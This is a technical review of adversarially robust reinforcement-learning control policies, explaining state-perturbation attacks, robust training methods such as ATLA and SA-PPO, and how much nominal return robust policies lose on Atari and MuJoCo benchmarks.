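# Conservatism and Lost Nominal Return in Adversarially Robust Control Policies

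## What is an adversarially robust control policy, and what is its nominal return?

A control policy is a rule that maps a machine's observations to its next action. In current robotics research, the rule is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network controls the machine, often in simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each action. An algorithm adjusts the network to increase the reward from later actions. A policy that performs very well can still fail when someone slightly changes the sensor readings. An adversarially robust policy keeps working under such changes, up to a stated size.

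When nobody is attacking, many robust policies score lower than ordinary ones, move more slowly or avoid manoeuvres that an ordinary policy completes. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) examined robust training on autonomous driving, mobile-robot navigation and gesture recognition, and concluded that the methods needed further advances before they could benefit robots in practice. Measuring this loss in performance requires a few definitions, which a single robot can illustrate.

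### A robot that steers by ten distances

Tai, Paolo and Liu (2017), in *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Turtlebot, a small wheeled research robot, to drive to a target without a map. At every time step, its network receives fourteen numbers: ten distances from a laser scanner covering the half-circle ahead, two numbers for the robot's previous velocity, and two for the distance and direction of the target. It outputs a forward speed of at most 0.5 metres per second and a turning rate of at most one radian per second. In the usual notation, the fourteen inputs are the state s, the two outputs are the action a, and the network is the policy π.

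The reward has three cases. The robot earns a bonus when it comes within a set distance of the target and a penalty when its smallest laser reading falls below a collision threshold, and either event ends the episode. At every other step the reward is proportional to the distance gained on the target since the step before. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode. Training algorithms usually multiply a reward that lies t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more. The quantity they try to maximise is the expected return

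J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The value function V(s) is the expected return when starting from state s and following the policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For the Turtlebot, a second network, the critic, estimates Q, and training shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. When there are only a few actions, as in Atari video games, an algorithm can drop the separate policy network and take the action with the largest Q-value. States, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and the discount factor together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions.

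### An adversary between the sensor and the network

Suppose someone can alter the ten distances before they reach the network, without moving the walls or the robot. If a wall is one metre ahead but the altered reading is three metres, the network outputs a speed suited to three metres, and the robot drives toward the wall at that speed.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this situation its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process or SA-MDP. It adds a set B(s) to the ordinary MDP, containing every observation that the adversary may substitute when the true state is s. The adversary itself is a function ν that selects one member of that set. A single time step then runs as follows:

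1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary, who knows s, passes the agent an observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The policy chooses an action on the basis of ν(s).
4. The environment computes the reward and the next state from that action and the true state s.

The fourth step depends on the false observation only through the action. Any return lost under attack therefore comes from a poor choice of action, as Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. They also note that the adversary knows the true state and may know the agent's Q-function, while the agent has only the false observation. For a fixed policy, finding the best attack is itself an MDP in which the adversary's actions are false observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning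 can train the adversary.

Zhang and colleagues also interpret the adversary ν as the worst measurement error that a sensor might produce. Their example is a car that plans its route from slightly wrong GPS coordinates and hits a wall. A partially observable MDP, the older model for imperfect sensors, does not cover this case because it assigns each observation a fixed probability given the state, whereas the worst-case error depends on the policy.

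Robust reinforcement learning includes several other problems with the same outline. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write them all as one maximin problem, in which the designer picks the policy whose return is highest when some uncertain quantity takes its worst value:

max over π, min over U, of J(π, U).

In the SA-MDP, U is the observation. In a robust MDP, it is the transition probabilities or the rewards. For example, the Turtlebot's readings are correct, but its floor is more slippery or its load heavier than in training. The action can also be uncertain. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the policy chooses a command from the true state, and the adversary adds a bounded error before the wheels carry it out. The policy still has correct information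 about where the robot is when the dynamics or actions change, but not under an observation attack, where it must respond the same way to every true state that could produce a given reading.

### Nominal return and attacked return

A policy's nominal return is the total reward it collects with no adversary, so that ν(s) = s at every step. Researchers also call this natural or clean reward. The policy's attacked return is the total it collects against an adversary. Researchers usually report both as undiscounted sums averaged over multiple episodes; Zhang and colleagues use fifty.

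Several measures combine nominal return and return under attack. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses the gap between nominal performance and performance under the strongest adversary. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) divides the change under attack by the nominal return, so zero means that an attack does no damage. Either measure can give a useless policy a good score. A Turtlebot that never moves makes no progress and hits nothing, with or without an attack, so its gap is zero. A claim about how much nominal return is lost to robustness therefore needs both returns and the nominal return of an ordinary policy for the same task.

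Running a policy enough times gives a reliable estimate of its nominal return, but its measured return under attack depends on the attack used. Zhang and colleagues took an ordinary policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a nominal return of 3,168. Random noise lowered it to 2,915. An attack guided by the critic lowered it to 1,799, and the strongest attack they tried, with the same limit on perturbation size, lowered it to 734. A stronger attack might exist, so a published attacked return is at best an upper limit on the return in the true worst case.

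### How large is a perturbation?

If the adversary could report any state whatever, the observation would be worthless and the problem trivial. Most work therefore confines ν(s) to a small neighbourhood of s:

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖s − ŝ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change in any single component. The adversary may therefore shift every component of the observation at once, each by at most the perturbation budget ε. Other norms are also used, but *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this one is typical.

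In their Atari tests, Zhang and colleagues scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 and set ε to 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. Perturbations of this size lowered a standard agent's score in Pong from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. For simulated robots, they used budgets such as 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d and 0.075 for Hopper. These applied to normalised state variables, so they are not in metres or radians. The Turtlebot's scanner reaches ten metres, and its network receives distances rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a budget of 1/255 can move each reading by about four centimetres, and 0.05 can move it by half a metre.

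A single ε for all inputs is convenient, but its physical meaning is doubtful. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, added a constant offset to one state variable at a time for a Hopper policy that normally scores 3,548. An offset of 0.4 on the torso's angle did not reduce the return (3,584), but the same offset on its angular velocity cut the return to 415. They add that sensitivity also changes over time, because a robot about to fall tolerates less error than a stable one. A policy that has to withstand equally large errors in every variable may be guarding against errors its sensors would never produce.

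Physical attacks can change part of the input by any amount, unlike attacks that make a faint change to every input. The printed patch in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) is a 25-centimetre square placed in view of a robot arm's cameras, and its colours may take any value from 0 to 1. *VLAGuard* (2026) varied the size of such a patch and found that an undefended robot policy failed in 70–80% of simulated tasks when the patch filled 2% of the field of view, and in all of them when it filled 5%.

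Attacks on lidar, the laser ranging that many driverless cars use, have grown quickly. With the equipment in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), an attacker could reliably insert about 60 false points into a scan. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) cites later attacks with 4,200 and 16,000 points, and one in which 1,000 points arranged as a wall were enough to trigger emergency braking. Other attacks erase 90–100% of the real points within a chosen sector, so a vehicle disappears from the scan. For mobile robots, *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) models a lidar attack as noise of up to five metres on each reading. That is ten times the half-metre error that a budget of 0.05 would allow the Turtlebot's adversary.

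The SA-MDP can accommodate all of these because B(s) can be any set. Benchmarks use a small ball by convention. A policy proven to resist a change of 1/255 per pixel may not resist a patch, so a loss of nominal return means little unless we know the set B(s) that the policy was built to withstand.

### What "conservative" means

In robust control, "conservative" can mean that a policy scores low or that it behaves cautiously. In offline reinforcement learning, it refers to a deliberate bias in the learning rule.

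Low scores and caution often go together, but each can occur without the other. Over a whole trip, the Turtlebot's reward for progress adds up to the starting distance minus the final distance, however many steps the trip takes. A robot moving at half speed therefore collects almost the same undiscounted return as one at full speed, and only discounting or a time limit penalizes its slowness. Detecting caution under a reward like this requires measuring travelling time separately, as Tai and colleagues did. The Hopper policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with an attack at every training step, in the SA-MDP paper, is an example of a low score without caution. Its nominal return was 6.1, compared with 3,168 for the ordinary policy, and a policy that scores 6.1 has barely learned to hop.

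Venkatesh and colleagues traced an agent's low score to its caution. The agent moves on a five-by-five grid, where each move loses one point, a gold cell adds ten, a bomb cell subtracts ten, and an episode stops after 1,000 moves. The adversary may report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. The defended agent keeps a list of cells it might be in and takes the action whose worst Q-value over that list is highest. It averaged −687 with no attacker present, and 69.7% of its logged episodes reached the 1,000-move limit without finding either gold or a bomb. The researchers then had the same Q-function choose actions greedily, taking the one with the highest value at the reported cell. The median return rose to 7.09, close to an ordinary agent's 7.38, though some bad runs pulled the mean down to −15. The learned values were therefore mostly sound, and the cautious decision rule caused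 nearly all of the loss. The researchers suspect that the loss was so large because of the attack budget, since one cell is a big error on a map five cells wide.

In offline reinforcement learning, conservatism addresses a different problem. The algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions out, so it tends to overestimate the value of actions that are not in the data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to the training loss that lowers the Q-values of actions the policy favours and raises those of actions in the data, which keeps the estimate of the policy's value below the true value in expectation. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe conservatism in this sense as the field's dominant design principle.

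Offline reinforcement learning and adversarial robustness share vocabulary because both can involve worst-case calculations. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that one classic form of offline pessimism amounts to giving every action outside the dataset the lowest possible reward. *RORL* (2022) combines the two problems by training policies from fixed data to withstand altered observations. But the uncertainty in offline learning is about what an action would do, whereas under an observation attack the effect of each action may be known exactly while the current state is uncertain. Only the low scores and cautious behaviour that result from uncertainty about the state count as drawbacks of adversarial robustness.

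### Does the loss lie in the problem or in the method?

For a given task and set B(s), every policy has a nominal return and a worst-case return under attack. Ordinary training tends to find policies whose nominal return is high but whose return collapses under attack. Robust training, whether it penalises changes in action or trains against an attacker, often finds policies for which both returns are middling. Researchers disagree about whether any policy achieves a high return in both cases.

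If no policy can provide the same protection without losing nominal return, the loss comes from the adversary's ability to make different states look alike. An engineer could then reduce the loss only by limiting that ability, for instance with a second sensor, or by accepting more risk. If such a policy exists, current training is failing to find it, and a better algorithm could recover the lost return without giving up protection.

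Both views have support. In the SA-MDP paper, Zhang and colleagues proved that there is not always a policy that is best in every state against the strongest adversary, yet their robust training raised the nominal return of a simulated humanoid. Li and colleagues hold that the best robust policy and the best ordinary policy coincide in most practical tasks, and they attribute the lost nominal return to optimisation. The answer may also vary within a task. In an open hall, an error of half a metre in the Turtlebot's readings hardly affects where it should steer, while in front of a doorway the same error can determine whether it should go forward.

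## Why would preparing for the worst case make a policy cautious?

A robot that cannot rule out a wall ahead has reason to slow down, even when no wall is there. The constructed example below uses payoffs chosen for easy arithmetic to show how much this caution reduces nominal return and when it is still worthwhile.

### Fast or slow at a doorway

A robot needs a gap at least 50 centimetres wide to pass through, and it can approach the gap fast or slowly. If the gap is too narrow, a fast robot crashes, while a slow one stops in time and turns round.

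| Action | Path clear | Path blocked | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −50 | −50 |
| Slow | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the robot's reading could come from either a clear path or a blocked one. The worst-case (maximin) rule picks the action with the highest minimum payoff, which is slow, at 2 compared with −50 for fast. An expected-value rule also uses the probability p that the path is blocked. Fast earns 10 − 60p on average and slow earns 6 − 4p, so fast is better whenever p is below 1/14, or about 7%. The worst-case rule doesn't use p, so it would pick slow even if only one path in a million were blocked.

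When nobody is attacking, the reading is correct. On a blocked path, slow is the right choice and loses nothing. On a clear path, slow gives up 4 points, but the robot makes this choice only if a blocked path could have produced the same reading. Such a clear state is ambiguous: the adversary's allowed perturbations include observations of states that call for a different action. Averaged over clear paths, the nominal loss is therefore

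4 × (share of clear states that are ambiguous).

This share grows with the perturbation budget ε. Suppose clear gaps are spread evenly between 50 and 150 centimetres and blocked gaps measure between 40 and 50. With an ε of 10 centimetres, clear gaps under 60 centimetres are ambiguous. These make up 10% of clear gaps, so the loss is 0.4 points. It rises to 1 point at 25 centimetres and 2 points at 50. At 100 centimetres every clear gap is ambiguous, and the robot always drives slowly. The loss also depends on the building's layout. If every clear gap were at least 90 centimetres wide, the robot would lose nothing until ε exceeded 40 centimetres.

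The same rule can keep a robot from attempting a manoeuvre at all. If the robot can also stop, earning 3 points on either path, the rule selects stopping because driving slowly can earn as little as 2. The robot then stops at every ambiguous doorway and gives up 7 points each time the path is clear. An expected-value rule would rank stopping above driving slowly only if p were above three quarters.

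The argument for the worst-case rule is that an attacker can change p. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 approaches with an ε of 10 centimetres, and 50 of the paths are blocked and 950 are clear. Of the clear gaps, 95 are under 60 centimetres wide and give unaltered readings between 50 and 60 centimetres. If an attacker disguises 5 of the blocked gaps with readings in that range, 5 in 100 of those readings hide a blocked path, and going fast is still the better choice. If the attacker disguises all 50, 50 in 145 readings hide a blocked path, or 34%, and going slow is clearly better. Records from ordinary operation would not show which of these situations the robot is in. Venkatesh and colleagues defend the minimum on similar grounds, arguing that an average mixes the dangerous state with harmless ones, while the attacker can pick the dangerous one every time. Any rule that weighs states by their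 probability has to estimate how often the attacker acts.

### Training against a learned adversary

Most robust policies are ordinary networks that become cautious during training, either by training against an adversary or through a penalty on changes in their actions. Few search for the worst candidate state each time they act.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, developed the adversarial route as alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). They distinguished fragile networks, which extract the wrong features from a slightly altered input, from weaknesses in the policy itself. To isolate the second problem, they solved a small grid maze exactly, using a table instead of a neural network. An attacker who could report a neighbouring cell in place of the agent's true one still made the agent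 run into a trap repeatedly. Since the agent had no network to improve, it needed a policy that allowed for false readings.

ATLA trains two networks, the agent and the adversary, in alternation:

1. With the adversary's network fixed, the agent runs in the simulator and receives only perturbed observations. The algorithm records these observations along with the agent's actions and rewards.
2. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update, adjusts the agent's network to increase its reward.
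3. With the agent's network fixed, the adversary receives the true state s and outputs a shift. The algorithm clips the shifted state so that it stays within B(s), the set of allowed observations, and passes it to the agent.
4. The adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward, and PPO adjusts its network to increase that amount.
5. The cycle repeats, with one update for each network per cycle in the published experiments.

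In the constructed doorway example, the adversary would soon learn to report blocked gaps as slightly more than 50 centimetres wide, since each crash earns it 50 points. A reading of 55 centimetres would then often precede a crash, so PPO would make the agent less likely to choose fast at that reading. The agent still maximises its average reward, as in ordinary training, but an adversary is active in every training episode. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to a p of 34%. The agent would remain cautious even if p were close to zero in use, because it cannot tell from a single reading of 55 centimetres that the attacker has gone.

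Past readings can help, because a gap that measured 90 centimetres a moment ago is unlikely to measure 45 now. The ATLA experiments therefore include agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

The procedure has practical drawbacks. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that it requires a second trained agent, and Venkatesh and colleagues describe the alternating training as resource-intensive and sometimes unstable. The adversary learns from the behaviour of a fixed agent, but *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that the agent keeps changing during training. The agent may therefore learn to withstand an adversary that is no longer the strongest one against it.

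### Penalising changes in action

If a policy acts almost identically on every observation in B(s), the adversary has little to gain. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a bound, Theorem 5 in the paper that introduced the SA-MDP. The bound uses the total variation distance D_TV between two probability distributions over actions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each action's probability. If a policy picks fast 90% of the time on one reading and 70% on another, and picks slow the rest of the time, the distance is 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common.

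Write V(s) for the policy's value with no adversary and Ṽ(s) for its value against the strongest one. The theorem reads

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and over ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|, γ is the discount factor and max|R| is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can give. The proof treats the attacked policy as simply a second policy, one that acts on ν(s) where the original acts on s. It then applies a known limit on how far the returns of two policies can differ when their action probabilities are close in every state.

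The theorem suggests a smoothness regulariser, a training penalty on changes in the policy's action when the observation changes by at most ε. SA-PPO adds one to PPO as follows:

1. The current policy runs in the simulator without an adversary, and the algorithm records the states it visits.
2. For each visited state s, the algorithm searches B(s) for the observation ŝ that changes the policy's action distribution most. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is easier to compute than total variation and places an upper limit on it. For the policies in these experiments, which output an average action plus random noise, this amounts to the squared change in the average action, scaled by the variance of the noise.
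3. The algorithm adds up the largest changes over all visited states, multiplies the sum by a weight κ and adds the result to PPO's ordinary loss.
4. An update to the network reduces the combined loss, and the cycle repeats. The budget rises steadily from zero to its final value during the first three quarters of training.

Zhang and colleagues carried out the search in the second step in two ways. One takes ten small, partly random steps towards larger changes in the action, and may miss the largest. The other, convex relaxation, replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with simpler limits that enclose it, which gives an upper bound on the change over all of B(s). No allowed observation can change the action by more than this bound, so lowering the bound limits how far an adversary can move the action. But the bound can exceed the largest possible change, in which case the penalty also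 falls on changes that no adversary could cause.

SA-DQN applies the same idea to deep Q-networks, the kind of agent used for Atari games. Because they always take the action with the highest Q-value, a false observation either leaves the action unchanged or switches it completely, and the total variation distance is always 0 or 1. The penalty therefore works on the Q-values. For a state s, let a* be the action the network currently prefers there. The algorithm looks for the observation in B(s) where some other action comes closest to beating a*, or beats it by most. The penalty is

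max{ max over ŝ in B(s), max over a ≠ a*, of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c },

where c is a small positive constant. It stops falling once a* leads by at least c on every allowed observation. The loss for the Q-network is the usual error in its value estimates plus κ times this penalty. The original Atari agents trained without the penalty for the first 1.5 million of their 6 million steps, so they had learned something about the game before it took effect.

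Smoothness training needs no extra episodes under attack, so Andam and colleagues consider it more sample-efficient than training against an adversary. Its weakness is that the penalty does not depend on reward, so it penalizes a change of action that would cause a crash as much as an equally large change that would make no difference.

### How little the bound guarantees

With a discount factor of 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, and α is 19,802 times the largest reward. The discounted return cannot exceed 100 times the largest reward in either direction, so the gap between V(s) and Ṽ(s) cannot exceed 200 times that reward. The theorem improves on this limit only when the total variation distance is below 200/19,802, or about 1%. For a policy with noisy continuous actions, a distance of 1% corresponds to the adversary shifting the average action by about one fortieth of the noise's standard deviation.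 For a deep Q-network, the theorem is useful only if no allowed perturbation changes the action in any state.

Andam and colleagues found an error in the constant. The correct value is 2·max|R|/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000 times the largest reward here, so the threshold stays at 1%. The threshold is now 1 − γ for any discount factor, so it becomes stricter as the task gets longer. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps. If an attack has a 1% chance of changing the action at each step, the chance of at least one changed action in 100 steps is 63%, and the theorem has to cover tasks in which one wrong action ruins everything that follows.

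Their version also averages the distance over the states the unattacked policy visits, instead of taking the largest distance over all states, so one sharp change in a rarely visited state no longer determines the result. This helps less than it might seem, because the result already reaches the obvious limit if an attacker can completely switch the policy in 1% of visited states.

A useless policy can also satisfy the bound perfectly. A policy that ignores its input, like the Turtlebot that never moves, has the same action distribution for every observation, so the distance is zero. Zhang and colleagues give a milder example with three states and two actions, in which the adversary may report any state as any other. The best ordinary policy has an expected return of 100 without an attack and 0 with one, while choosing actions by coin toss gives 50 in both cases. The theorem limits the difference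 between the returns with and without an attack but sets no minimum for either, so a training method that reduces this difference must rely on the other terms in its loss to keep the nominal return high.

### Hedging, over-smoothing and failed learning

Robust training can lower nominal return through three different mechanisms.

**Hedging**, the loss in the doorway example, occurs when the policy chooses an action that is acceptable in every state the reading allows, though a better one exists for the true state. Venkatesh and colleagues' grid agent did this even with no attacker present, because on average 3.64 cells remained possible at each decision. Having many possible states does no harm if the same action is best in all of them. When the researchers applied the same worst-case rule with a small budget to CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, the unattacked policy reached the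 maximum score of 500 in all five training runs. Hedging is the only one of the three mechanisms that would remain if training worked perfectly and the designer really wanted the best worst case.

**Over-smoothing** removes sharp reactions that were correct. A robot that drives at 0.5 metres per second through clear gaps and at 0.1 towards blocked ones must change its speed abruptly at 50 centimetres. With an ε of 10 centimetres, this jump is penalised at every gap between 40 and 60 centimetres. If the robot instead increased its speed gradually, from 0.1 at 50 centimetres to 0.5 at 150, no allowed perturbation could change its speed by more than 0.04. Because SA-PPO squares the changes, the total penalty over evenly spread gaps would fall to about a twentieth. But the robot would now pass through a one-metre gap at 0.3 metres per second, although no allowed perturbation could make a blocked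 path look like that gap. Hedging would have slowed it only below 60 centimetres.

SA-DQN's penalty creates a contradiction at the same boundary. If the network ranks fast above slow at a gap of 55 centimetres and slow above fast at 45, the penalty pushes it towards each ranking at the other gap as well. No set of Q-values can satisfy both requirements. Training can remove the conflict by making the network rank the same action higher on both sides, and which action that is depends on the rewards, the weight κ and the states in the training data. If it is fast, the robot is less cautious than before and crashes into blocked gaps, so over-smoothing can reduce safety as well as speed.

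Researchers who smooth policies for other reasons, such as to stop a robot's motors from jittering, have met the same problem. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) explain in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* that early methods limited how quickly the action could change across all inputs, and that later methods applied the limit only locally because smoothness reduced the range of behaviour a network could represent. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that broad penalties on sensitivity to the input can harm performance as the smoothing gets stronger. In adversarial training, the weight κ controls the strength of the smoothing. In the ATLA paper, a Hopper policy trained with SA-PPO at the largest weight tested, 1.0, had a nominal return of 1,436, less than half that of an ordinary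 policy.

**Failed learning** occurs when attacks during training keep the agent from reaching the states where it would earn a reward, leaving it nothing to learn the task from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. In open country, the agent can recover even when an attacker hides almost everything from it, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, however long training lasts. If the bridge is the only route to the goal, the agent never learns that reaching the goal earns a reward.

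This can happen suddenly, as another constructed example shows. Suppose that crossing the bridge takes 50 steps and that one wrong step ends the episode. If the attack causes a wrong step 2% of the time, the agent still crosses in 36% of episodes and has plenty of successes to learn from. At 10%, it crosses in only 0.5% of them. An untrained agent also makes its own mistakes, so it would cross even less often. This is a reason to raise the budget gradually, as SA-PPO does. ATLA's attacks also start weak, because its adversary begins untrained.

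The clearest evidence of failed learning is the Hopper policy with a nominal return of 6.1, which Zhang and colleagues attacked at every training step with an adversary guided by the critic. Under the same kind of attack, this policy scored 4.4 and the ordinary policy scored 1,799. Hedging cannot explain this, because a far better policy for the attacked task existed and training did not find it. Attacking only half of the training steps raised the nominal return to just 174.

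Schott and colleagues also show a grid in which an agent planning for the worst case avoids the path to the goal. The set of possible disturbances, here to the agent's movements, is so large that every route to the goal seems too dangerous. The result resembles failed learning, but the planner, robust value iteration, is given the whole map and calculates the worst case directly, so it doesn't need to discover the reward by trial and error. More training would therefore not change the agent's choice, though a smaller set of disturbances could.

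Nominal return alone does not show which mechanism is at work, but simple experiments can help separate them. For a policy with an explicit worst-case rule, switching to the greedy rule, as Venkatesh and colleagues did, shows how much return hedging lost. If a smoothness-trained policy slows down even where no blocked path is within ε, that suggests over-smoothing. If an ordinary policy does better than the robust one even under the attack used in training, the robust policy probably failed to learn.

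## How much nominal return do robust policies lose on simulated benchmarks?

Robust policies typically lose close to zero nominal return on Atari video games and a few per cent on tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, but the loss varies widely between methods and tasks. Researchers have measured it mostly on these two benchmarks. In Atari, a deep Q-network (DQN) receives the screen image and picks one of a few joystick moves. In MuJoCo, a policy receives joint positions and velocities and sets the motor forces of a walking or running robot.

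### Atari games

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares an ordinary DQN with robust agents on four games, using a perturbation budget of 1/255. The established robust methods in the comparison date from 2020 to 2022. SA-DQN has two versions, one that uses gradients to search for the worst perturbation and one that bounds the perturbation's effect by convex relaxation. RADIAL-DQN also computes bounds, and penalises overlap between the preferred action's possible Q-values and those of other actions. WocaR-DQN estimates the worst value an attacker could force and combines it with the ordinary learning target.

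Each cell below gives the average score over 50 episodes, first without an attack and then under an attack that takes ten gradient steps away from the agent's preferred action. The scores come from the paper's extended version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025).

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
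| DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 33.9 / 0.0 | 1,317 / 22 | 41,492 / 0 |
| SA-DQN, gradient search | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.6 / 23.4 | 1,249 / 966 | 33,380 / 20,482 |
| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 46,372 / 44,960 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.1 / 33.3 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 46,224 / 45,990 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 1,315 / 1,312 | 43,686 / 45,636 |

All the robust methods keep the maximum score in Pong at this budget, so the game is too easy to separate them. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road as many times as possible, SA-DQN with convex relaxation made 30.0 crossings, 12% fewer than DQN. Its bounds proved that no allowed perturbation could change its action on any frame. RADIAL-DQN had the same guarantee on 99.8% of frames and still made 33.1 crossings, so most of SA-DQN's loss was unnecessary for protection at this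 budget.

The largest loss in nominal return was on RoadRunner, where SA-DQN with gradient search scored 20% below DQN. The convex version scored 12% above DQN, and under attack it scored more than twice as high as the gradient version. The gradient version was therefore worse than the convex version on both nominal and attacked return, which a trade-off between the two cannot explain. The gradient search can miss the most damaging observation, which helps explain the weak protection but not the lower nominal score.

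All these agents were trained against an attack budget of 1/255, and some lose their protection at slightly larger budgets. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN with convex relaxation fell from 44,960 to 20,910 when the attack's budget rose to 3/255, and to 3,074 at 5/255. RADIAL-DQN still scored 23,248 at 5/255. The small losses in the table are therefore for agents trained to resist only very faint changes to the image.

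Methods from before 2020 did worse. Zhang and colleagues tested an older scheme that attacks half of the training frames. Agents trained this way scored 10.1 in Pong and 25.4 in Freeway without an attacker, and an attack still reduced them to the minimum score in both games. They also cite a robust imitation method, in which a second network learns to copy a Q-network's actions. That second network scored 239 in BankHeist, where their ordinary DQN scored 1,308.

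### Walking and running robots

In their MuJoCo experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that adding a smoothness penalty to PPO often raised nominal return. On Hopper, ordinary PPO scored 3,168, and the two versions with the penalty, both called SA-PPO, scored 3,523 and 3,704. On Walker2d, PPO scored 4,620 and the SA-PPO versions scored 4,912 and 4,487. The biggest gain was on Humanoid, whose state has 376 variables. PPO scored 5,271 there, and the SA-PPO versions scored 6,624 and 6,401. Under the strongest attack on Humanoid, PPO scored 884 and the SA-PPO versions scored 6,074 and 4,690.

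They repeated the test with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm whose policy chooses actions without random noise. The penalty raised its nominal return on Walker2d from 1,870 to as much as 4,540, and on the four-legged Ant from 1,487 to as much as 2,254. On Hopper it lowered the return by 5–7%. Most of the large gains came where ordinary training had done badly. DDPG's 1,870 on Walker2d was well under half of PPO's return on the same robot, so the penalty may simply have helped the algorithm learn to walk.

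In their 2025 paper on policy optimisation, Li and colleagues ran a larger comparison, training 17 agents per method and reporting the median. The second number in each cell is the lowest return under six attacks.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
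| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| ARPO | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |

SA-PPO's nominal return was within about 5% of PPO's or higher. RADIAL-PPO lost 46% on Walker2d and 19% on Ant, and WocaR-PPO lost 24% on Ant. ARPO, which optimises only the return against the strongest adversary it can find, lost between 32% and 72%.

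ARPO lost a lot of nominal return but usually withstood attack no better than SA-PPO. SA-PPO had both a higher nominal return and a higher attacked return on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. ARPO had a higher attacked return only on Walker2d, by 273 points, and its nominal return there was 2,780 points lower. However, ARPO is the most robust of the five policies on every robot when robustness is measured by the percentage of return that an attack removes. On Ant, an attack removes just 3% of ARPO's return, because its nominal return is already low.

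### Off-policy training

PPO discards its experience after each update. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy, meaning it also learns from stored experience from earlier versions of the policy, and it usually needs far fewer simulator steps. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi and colleagues added several defences to SAC and reran the main PPO methods alongside them.

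Robust-PPO and Robust-SAC use SA-PPO's smoothness penalty. SAC-PPO applies ATLA's alternating training to a SAC agent and a PPO adversary. In PA-ATLA, the adversary chooses a direction in which to push the agent's action, and a separate calculation finds an observation that pushes it that way.

The paper's own methods, both called VALT, need no separately trained adversary. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so the agent's value estimates already indicate which false observation would do the most harm. VALT-SOFT trains a model to pick a false observation ŝ with probability

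ν(ŝ | s) ∝ p(ŝ | s) · exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α),

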